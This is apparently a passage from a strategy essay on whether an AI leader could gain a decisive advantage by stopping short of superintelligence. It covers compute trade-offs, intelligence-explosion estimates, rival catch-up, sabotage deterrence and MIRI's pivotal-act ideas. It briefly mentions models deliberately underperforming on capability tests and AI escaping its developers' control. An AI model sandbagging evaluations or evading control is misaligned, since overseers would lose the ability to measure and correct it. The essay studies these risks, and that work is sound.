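At any time, a leader has a limited number of chips, which it can use to train a stronger model, run experiments, run copies of its current model or test that model for safety. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and for training that did not directly produce a public model.

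Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day's work by one researcher. At those rates, OpenAI could run enough copies to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for running models on this work, leaving none for paying customers.

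The estimates in Cunningham and colleagues imply a rough exchange rate between stronger models and more copies. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each point is worth having about 16% to 35% more copies. Doubling the training is therefore worth about two to four times as many copies of the old model. In symbols, the amount of AI labour is proportional to

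K × Tᵃ

where K is the computing power for running copies, T is the computing power for training, and a is between about 1 and 2. A leader that wanted as much labour as possible would put half of its chips into training if a is 1 and two-thirds if a is 2.

If that leader then set aside a fifth of all its chips for safety testing, both K and T would fall by a fifth. Its AI labour would fall by 36% if a is 1 and by 49% if a is 2, so testing reduces AI labour by more than its share of the chips. A leader that stopped training could immediately double or triple its copies, if the same chips can both train and run models. This would be a one-time increase, while a rival that kept training would continue to improve. All of these figures are very rough, because the value of a point comes from dividing the results of two older studies that used different tasks and models, and the formula ignores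 experiments.

The formula also assumes that enough copies can make up for any lack of skill, which Tadepalli thinks is implausible. By the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, only some of which AI can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research output can never exceed

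L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human researchers would produce alone, and σ measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With the paper's main value for σ, 0.61, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies the leader runs. At 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold.

Better models without more copies have the opposite problem, because a fixed number of AI researchers who learn to do more kinds of work are spread over more tasks. A leader that stopped at human-level AI would therefore want to know exactly which tasks its AI still could not do, because automating the last few could matter more than running another million copies.

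### Factories, robots and field tests

Building weapons and industrial capacity involves delays that developing software does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. They add that slow progress in robotics may keep AI from manufacturing enough of them quickly.

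Suppose a new weapon programme needs three years for design, four for building factories and three for testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Even instant design would leave seven years. With design ten times faster and factory building twice as fast, the total would be 5.3 years. Finishing in one year would require a tenfold speedup across the whole programme.

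AI could help with the factories by planning the work, redesigning parts so that existing machines can make them, and finding faults early. It has less effect on how long concrete takes to set or a specialised machine takes to arrive. Chip manufacturing is an extreme case. Ord's example of an improvement that takes decades is designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. AI already helps design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest it could speed up the robotics needed to automate their production.

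Robots could eventually build more robots, but existing factories have to make the first ones. Their software also has to work in the physical world. Visual perception caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in the best models, although the models' scores have been improving quickly. A leader with millions of AI engineers might solve the software problem long before it had millions of robots.

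Simulation could replace some field tests and help engineers choose the most informative ones. But a simulation of the ocean or of an enemy's defences is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on. Some tests also have a minimum length, since testing how a sensor performs through a year of weather takes a year. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time.

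These delays hold back some capabilities much more than others. An AI can test a cyberattack on a copy of the target software within minutes. An engineered virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. Destruction can therefore need less industry than defence, and it needs less than occupying a country or shooting down its missiles. A leader whose AI was far more advanced than its factories might reach what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage years before it could dominate anyone.

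### Why capability may not come in chosen amounts

A leader that needed only to find missile launchers in satellite images could train a narrow system to do it. Building an AI that excels only at planning, coding or research is harder, because developers usually get those skills from general training that improves many abilities together. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is a general-purpose model whose most dangerous ability turned out to be hacking.

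AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. In principle, a leader could develop AI only for those tasks. But a system built to score better on narrow tests might discover a general method, such as a way of learning from very few examples. Its developers could then use that method everywhere and build a much broader system than the leader had aimed for.

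When developers finish training a model, they also don't know everything it can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that the field has no general way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the testers asked badly or gave it poor tools, or if the model deliberately did worse than it could. Better tools and further training can also raise a finished model's performance without the expense of building a new one. A leader's AI might therefore keep getting more capable even after the leader froze its largest training runs.

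Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, suggest that a system might not stay long at the level its leader wanted. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A developer that had planned to stop at half the human score would have had at most eight months between falling short of that level and exceeding it.

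But that 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard one, the same model scored 70.3%, so nearly 30 points depended on the setup. Measuring from the score at the test's launch also exaggerates the speed of general progress, since researchers design such tests around things that current models can't do. And a perfect score can't show how much further the ability goes, or whether the model can run a company, plan a campaign or do a simple task like counting coffee mugs.

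How much an AI seems to improve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with the average time it works before making a mistake. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but fails a tenth as often. At 100%, the time between mistakes becomes infinite, although the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. A leader that tracked only the percentage could think its AI had levelled off just when it became reliable enough to carry out a long plan unaided.

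AI progress looks similarly fast when measured by task length. Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At this rate, an AI that can do a month's work would arrive only about nine months after one that can do a week's.

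The risk of overshooting grows once AI does the research. Barnett and Scher expect that a national project seeking a decisive advantage would, by default, automate AI development first and then use that AI to develop other technology. The project would then build increasingly powerful systems before it started on the weapon it wanted. This kind of automation is already well under way. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

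Suppose a leader needs three months to test a new model, debate the results and decide whether to stop. At today's pace, its researchers would make three months of progress during the review. If AI made research ten times faster, they would make two and a half years' worth. The leader could avoid this by pausing research during each review, and some researchers have proposed speed limits on self-improvement for similar reasons. But a leader that relies on automated research to reach its target would have to pause its most productive AI systems at the right time, and its tests may not show when that is.

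### Whether computing power would slow an intelligence explosion

How easily a leader could overshoot depends largely on whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips. The argument that it can starts from the returns to research effort, usually written r. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort improves the software enough to more than double the effort again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

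Chan and colleagues then work out what this would mean if AI could do all the research. They start from an estimate that better software alone now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With average values from the 2025 study, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

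This calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The value of r is also uncertain, and its 90% ranges extend well below 1 for two of the three research areas. The estimates come from years in which developers were adding chips very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones.

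Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so a developer with plenty of AI researchers could keep accelerating with the chips it has. Their other model accounts for the fact that frontier experiments need more computing power as the largest AI models grow. In that model, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

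More efficient algorithms do not by themselves remove the limit that compute places on experiments. They let a given experiment run on less compute, but they also make the largest training run more powerful, so an experiment that has to keep up with the frontier needs as much compute as before. Developers might get around this by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, which they can already do to some extent. Nobody outside the companies has good data on how well this works.

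Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the bottleneck, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also suggest why history may overstate this problem. Developers had more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock, they might look for different ones.

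A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026. That would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If its engineers became four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, the gain was about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. An average over 16 points could hide a recent jump, and developers have released stronger models since.

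Tadepalli's estimates from October 2026 are closer to the threshold of r = 1. An explosion requires progress in both how many research tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them. Each kind of progress has its own r, with a central estimate of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it isn't evidence against the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu found in their second model.

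Time could be a limit even with unlimited chips. Ord shows that progress can approach infinity by a particular date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Adjusting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but training a new model can take three months or more, and there is probably some minimum time. Progress could still be very fast with such a minimum. If each round took a month and doubled the AI's ability, 12 doublings in a year would increase it about 4,000-fold.

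Forecasters have not settled the question either. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was predicting a different event, since an AI could build its successor without progress accelerating much.

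The estimates are too uncertain to show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and the argument that limited chips would prevent one rests on an assumption about experiments that nobody has tested properly. However, a leader could overshoot without an explosion. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Scarce computing power would make stopping easier, because the leader could decide whether to continue with each new data centre. If AI can keep improving through software alone, the leader has to decide while that improvement is already under way on its existing chips.

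## How long a lead lasts and how rivals respond

If a leader stops improving its AI, it can use its advantage only until a rival catches up. A rival that is six months behind and keeps working catches up in six months. During that time, the leader can turn its AI into weapons or wealth, while the rival can keep developing its own AI, steal the leader's work or try to sabotage it.

### How far ahead a leader has to be

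An AI that could defeat every army in today's world might not defeat a rival whose own AI is almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who illustrate this with numbered capability levels, think a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may require a wide gap, such as having AI at level 30 while competitors are at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level, AI gives a DSA over everyone below it, even a rival one level down.

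Suppose the leader's AI finds 1,000 unknown flaws in a rival's networks. If the rival has no comparable AI, the leader can use all of them. If the rival's AI finds and patches 95% of the same flaws, 50 remain. Those 50 may be enough to break into some systems, so a small lead still has some value. But the leader can't count on having a flaw left in every system it needs to disable at once.

Aschenbrenner thinks a fairly short lead could be enough for a decisive advantage. In Situational Awareness, he cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years at the old pace. The comparison has limits, since Iraq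 had no nuclear weapons and the coalition wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, not to rule Iraq.

He adds that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months might then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. This argument gives little reason to expect a decisive advantage for a leader that wants to stop at human level, since the months matter only if the leader uses them to build something much more capable.

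### Leads measured in time and in ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2019 that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) could arise even if AI progress is gradual. He assumed that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years would have been enough to take over the world. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, it would be between about 4 months and 3 years during the AI transition. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

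If research becomes three times faster, a six-month lead amounts to eighteen months of progress at the old pace. But the lead may shrink or grow as research speeds up, depending on who gets the faster research and when.

If the speed-up comes from the leader's own AI, and the rival has to develop an equivalent by itself, a six-month lead stays six months long but comes to represent three times as much progress. Over the first six months, the leader makes eighteen months of progress at the old pace while the rival makes six, so the gap grows from six months of old-pace progress to eighteen. The rival then reaches the same speed and needs another six months to get to where the leader is at that point.

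Now suppose both sides get the faster research on the same day, perhaps because a company sells the AI to anyone who will pay. The leader is still ahead by only six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in two months.

Kokotajlo later decided he had confused these two ways of measuring a lead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the competitors to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo therefore withdrew his central argument, though he still thought a DSA was possible if progress was concentrated enough. He guessed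 that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get one.

The correction seems right, and it makes gradual progress much less likely to lead to dominance. Developers that sell their best models are closer to the second case than the first, because their competitors can use the same models for research. Even in the first case, the lead is not large by the standards of the Gulf War. To fit 20 years of progress into six months, research would have to run 40 times faster, and the leader would still need factories that could build the resulting weapons in time.

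A narrow lead could be larger than these averages suggest. A commenter on the review distinguished a "broad" DSA across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important field. Progress in a new field is often fast at first, while researchers make the easy discoveries, and then slows. A leader that entered such a field early might be far ahead for a short time even if its AI was only slightly better in general. It would have to act before its rivals made the same rapid progress.

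### What shortens a lead

Theft can erase a lead in quality almost overnight, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner worries that if China stole an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might go faster than the United States by taking fewer precautions.

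A rival that steals the leader's model still needs computers to run it. If the leader can run 10 million copies and the rival has 7% as much computing power, the rival can run 700,000. The rival also needs people who know how to use and improve the model. Although Soviet spies passed on secrets from inside the Manhattan Project, the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

Followers can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers, often by paying for ordinary access, and trains its own model on them. This is useful mainly for catching up, since the answers come from a model that already exists. The leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it earns less. Kokotajlo points out in a review that a company that hoards its innovations may lose out to competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the money.

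Open publication gives rivals the ideas directly. Sotala's blog post *AI risk model* (2016) cites Bostrom's argument that if everyone has the same algorithms, hardware may become the main limit. If AI needs a lot of hardware, a few rich organisations might then stay ahead for a while, but if it needs less, many groups could build it.

Better algorithms gradually lower that hardware barrier. Suppose a follower has one-fourteenth of the leader's computing power, and the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The follower could train a model as capable as the leader's current one in about two years and five months, without adding any chips. Estimates of the actual factor range from 1.5 to 10, which would put the time needed anywhere from six and a half years to fourteen months. By then, the leader will have a better model unless it has stopped improving.

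These methods help followers more than they help the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's observation that additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it.

### What lengthens a lead

Sotala thought in 2016 that fierce competition made a single dominant project relatively unlikely to last. He listed a few things that could keep one dominant: a breakthrough that is hard to guess and stays secret, hardware that only a few organisations can afford, regulation that lets only authorised groups build AI, or a takeoff too short for anyone else to respond. He wasn't sure about the first, and asked how often a secret breakthrough had put one company far ahead in anything but a niche field.

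Hardware and regulation can reinforce each other. Sotala mentions Gwern Branwen's suggestion that governments could easily regulate chip production because it depends on a few large factories. The United States has since used controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to hold China back, which protects the American lead without requiring American developers to keep secrets.

A leader's reputation may also attract talented people and investment, and having more users gives it more data. Big companies sometimes lobby for rules that make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Automated research could widen the lead much more, as in RAND's model of diverging leads, if the leader keeps the AI to itself.

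An intelligence explosion might still leave nobody with a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the leader has to remain in control of its AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. But a leader that slows down for safety risks losing its lead. Sotala remarks that if developers successfully confine the first AIs, other projects get time to catch up. Deliberately limiting an AI's abilities has the same effect, unless the leader can use the AI productively while its rivals are still building theirs.

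### The gap in late 2026

The easiest rivals to measure are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary ones had already achieved. By this measure, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

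Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably a better guide to the real gap.

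The gap in cyber operations has narrowed. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one.

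These figures compare only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any lead a developer has inside its own laboratory. They do show that a lag of a few months can last for years. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

China is much further behind in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed the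 Huawei site.

The Huawei Horinger site now has about the same capacity as the world's largest site had in August 2024, which puts it more than two years behind. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will have fallen from 7% of that capacity to about 3% by then.

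One of the main bottlenecks for AI chips is a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its own domestic supply, it would have only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

Chinese models are only months behind, even though the largest Chinese data centres are years behind. Imitation and efficient training probably explain part of the difference, and access to foreign chips explains another part. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can use Western chips without importing them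 by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

The United States is now trying to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) quotes unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. It is too early to tell how much the rule will lengthen the American lead.

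Washington could also shorten the lead by allowing direct chip sales to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

An American first mover could currently expect a lead of three to ten months over the best models that anyone can download. That might be long enough for a surprise cyberattack, but it is far too short to build the satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors that a disarming strike would need, unless the leader first made its rivals fall much further behind.

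### Sabotage and preventive attack

A rival that expects to lose the competition may attack the leader's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already constrains the major powers. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might start with covert operations that degrade a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed.

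Rivals would have a reason to do this whether or not the leader could control its AI, because an AI that escaped control would endanger every country and one that obeyed the leader would threaten everyone else. If the leader knows this, it should not make the attempt.

MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project and damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to say in advance how they would escalate. These measures would be hard for the leader to accept, because it would have to leave its most valuable project open to inspection and attack.

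The main objections are that such a project may not stay visible and vulnerable for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few giant data centres. A rival could delay the leader by destroying its largest site, but this progress would continue elsewhere. As training becomes more efficient and easier to spread across several sites, the leader may eventually not need a giant one.

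Cyberattacks may also stop working before missiles do. A leader could use thousands of AIs to find and fix its own security flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that even countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks during wars. If covert sabotage became impossible, rivals would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear-armed state. Deterrence that depends on bombing is dangerous, especially if a government greatly overestimates how powerful an AI a data centre is training.

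The threat also works only if governments roughly agree on how dangerous AI is. A leading country that thinks its AI is harmless will not expect an attack, and may not understand a warning. Nuclear deterrence has this problem too, but a nuclear explosion is a clear event. An AI project improves a little every week, and governments have not agreed on how much progress would trigger an attack.

Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This suggests that a leader in AI might be able to do a great deal without being attacked, although a nuclear programme that would take years to become a threat is less alarming than an AI project that might become one in months.

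A simple calculation shows why the form of attack matters. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units of value if the leader came to dominate it, and sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this. Sabotage is worthwhile when

q × 0.5 × 100 > C

where q is the chance that the leader's project would otherwise bring dominance, and C is the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. If bombing a data centre costs 20, the rival should do it only when q is above 40%. If covert hacking costs 2, anything above 4% is enough. A leader that convinced its rival that the true figure was 10% would have removed the reason for the bombing but not for the hacking.

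### Whether a lower target would reassure rivals

A leader that aimed for AI short of superintelligence would remove some of its rivals' reasons to attack. Weaker AI is less likely to escape control, so a rival that mainly feared an accident would be less alarmed. Steady economic growth from human-level AI would also give rivals no obvious moment to strike.

A rival that mainly feared domination would care about what the leader could do to it, so a limited system could alarm it more than a general one. If Russia learned that the United States had an AI that could find its mobile missile launchers, it would feel threatened even if the AI could do nothing else. If a leader announced that it was seeking a decisive advantage without superintelligence, its rivals would conclude that they were the target.

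Announcements affect what others prepare for. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world he describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that no full race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open. The new chip rule suggests that rivalry has grown since then.

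They illustrate the incentives with a payoff table. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs racing is still as good as restraint if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races.

The result changes if racing alone is even slightly worse than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2.5, because the winner might lose control of its AI. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. Each country would be willing to stop only if it was fairly confident that the other had stopped too.

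Satellites could provide some of that confidence. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting and measuring its cooling units. They could tell that some buildings were operating, because one had water vapour above a cooling tower and the fans on others appeared to be moving. They also inferred that one group of nearly identical buildings probably held no powerful AI chips, because it had far less cooling. But their 90% interval for the site's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost a fourfold range, and cooling units don't show what the computers are doing.

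Rivals would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres to learn whether the leader was training a new model or running copies of an old one. Even then, they might not learn how capable the model was, since its own developers may not know. A limit on training would be easier to check than a limit on capability, but it would restrain capability less as better software got more out of the same computers.

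The leader also has a reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors could learn the secrets that keep it ahead. *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others for delaying superintelligence, accepts this loss of secrecy. According to Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan in 2026, it has the United States and China adopting "tremendous transparency around AI research" to prevent a race. This could work if both countries want to avoid superintelligence. It is much less attractive to a leader that wants to dominate its rival without superintelligence, since openness would give away its lead.

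Even if the leader agreed to inspections and proved that it had stopped training larger models, it could resume quickly. Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement would hold near superintelligence, because "breakout", in which one side suddenly starts racing again, would be too easy. A leader with human-level AI and millions of chips would already have most of what it needed to do so. Its rival would also have to find out what the existing AI was for, which would be hard because, from outside the building, a program that searches satellite images for missile launchers looks much like one that searches them for diseased crops.

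## The case for building only the capability a strategy needs

A leader that stops improving its AI gives its rivals time to catch up, so it needs a good reason to stop. The usual one is that it might lose control of a more capable system. The argument for stopping short has four premises:

1. Some capability below superintelligence is enough for the leader's aim.
2. The risk of losing control rises with capability.
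3. The developer can identify the level that is enough and stop there.
4. The leader can hold the advantage it gains.

If all four are true, going further adds danger and brings the leader nothing it needs.

### A question about specific capabilities

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise this possibility in their 2025 research agenda. In one of their scenarios, the US government runs a national project to win the race to advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. They ask what form the decisive advantage would take. They think it "may be much safer" for a project to aim at a specific strategic capability than to build superintelligence first and work out how to use it later. A project with a definite target could keep its AI less capable, which would lower the risk of misalignment, in which the AI has goals its developers did not intend.

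Barnett and Scher's agenda mostly lists questions for others to answer. These include whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, whether cyberattacks or mass persuasion would be sufficient, and whether a project could win without violence by demonstrating its capabilities, guaranteeing to share the benefits, or convincing other countries that misalignment is a serious danger. Their most concrete suggestion is AI that can take over human jobs, which could give its developer a large economic lead without pushing AI capabilities higher. They say the developer could "potentially" turn this lead into stable control, but that step is the weakest part of the economic route.

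Barnett and Scher still reject the whole strategy and recommend an international halt to frontier AI. They think a national project would carry a low risk of misuse but high risks of lost control, war and harmful lock-in, where the world gets stuck with bad values or a bad regime. They also expect advanced AI systems, unlike earlier weapons, to have their own goals, which might make any attempt to dominate through them fundamentally flawed. Aiming for less capability would mainly reduce the risk of losing control. It would do little about war or lock-in, because rivals would still face a country that wanted to dominate them.

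### Pivotal acts and limited AI

The idea of building only as much AI as a plan needs predates the agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed it around the "pivotal act". The LessWrong user Raemon (2022) writes in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that the term had an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, in 2015 and spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Arbital defined pivotal acts as actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

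In practice, the term usually means stopping anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's standard example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. He does not recommend this, but thinks such an act would require slightly less power than burning all GPUs would. In a gentler example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so they do a year's work on AI safety in under an hour.

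Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, a pivotal act is meant to prevent a catastrophe rather than to rule. But anyone who could stop every government and company from building advanced AI would be close to having a decisive advantage.

Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between AI "genies" and "sovereigns". As Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it, a genie carries out a series of limited orders, while a sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of long-term goals. The article says a genie might be safer because, among other reasons, it can ask its users what they meant, each of its tasks has an end, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Even so, the article suggests that building a genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

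Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, proposed that the first sufficiently advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AIs from destroying the world six months later, because a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous. He measured a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its actions look. For example, an AI that searches every possible field for strategies is more dangerous than one that searches a single field, so designers should make the wider searches rare and have people approve each one. By this standard, a plan to bomb data centres could count as less dangerous than a plan to persuade governments, if the persuasion took a cleverer AI.

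In the same year, MIRI (2017) reached a similar recommendation by working backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the time during which AI might cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a new technology that AI had helped to develop. It therefore wanted developers to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for that job. The project would also need strong security, trustworthy leaders and enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not think any existing project met these conditions.

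In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a new objective of getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

### Whether a limited AI would be enough

Yudkowsky himself came to argue that no AI limited enough to be safe could stop a competitor from building a lethal one six months later. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that nobody has found a way to do this with weak AI because there isn't one. He reasons that if a weak AI could do the task, people could already do it without AI. If they can't, they need a system that can think of things they could not, which he considers dangerous.

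This argument leaves out tasks that are simple but enormous. No country can hire ten million extra analysts to study satellite images or inspect computer code, but a country with enough chips could run ten million AIs to do this work. None of them would need to think of anything a person couldn't. A task may therefore be out of reach today because it would cost too much, not because it requires superhuman insight.

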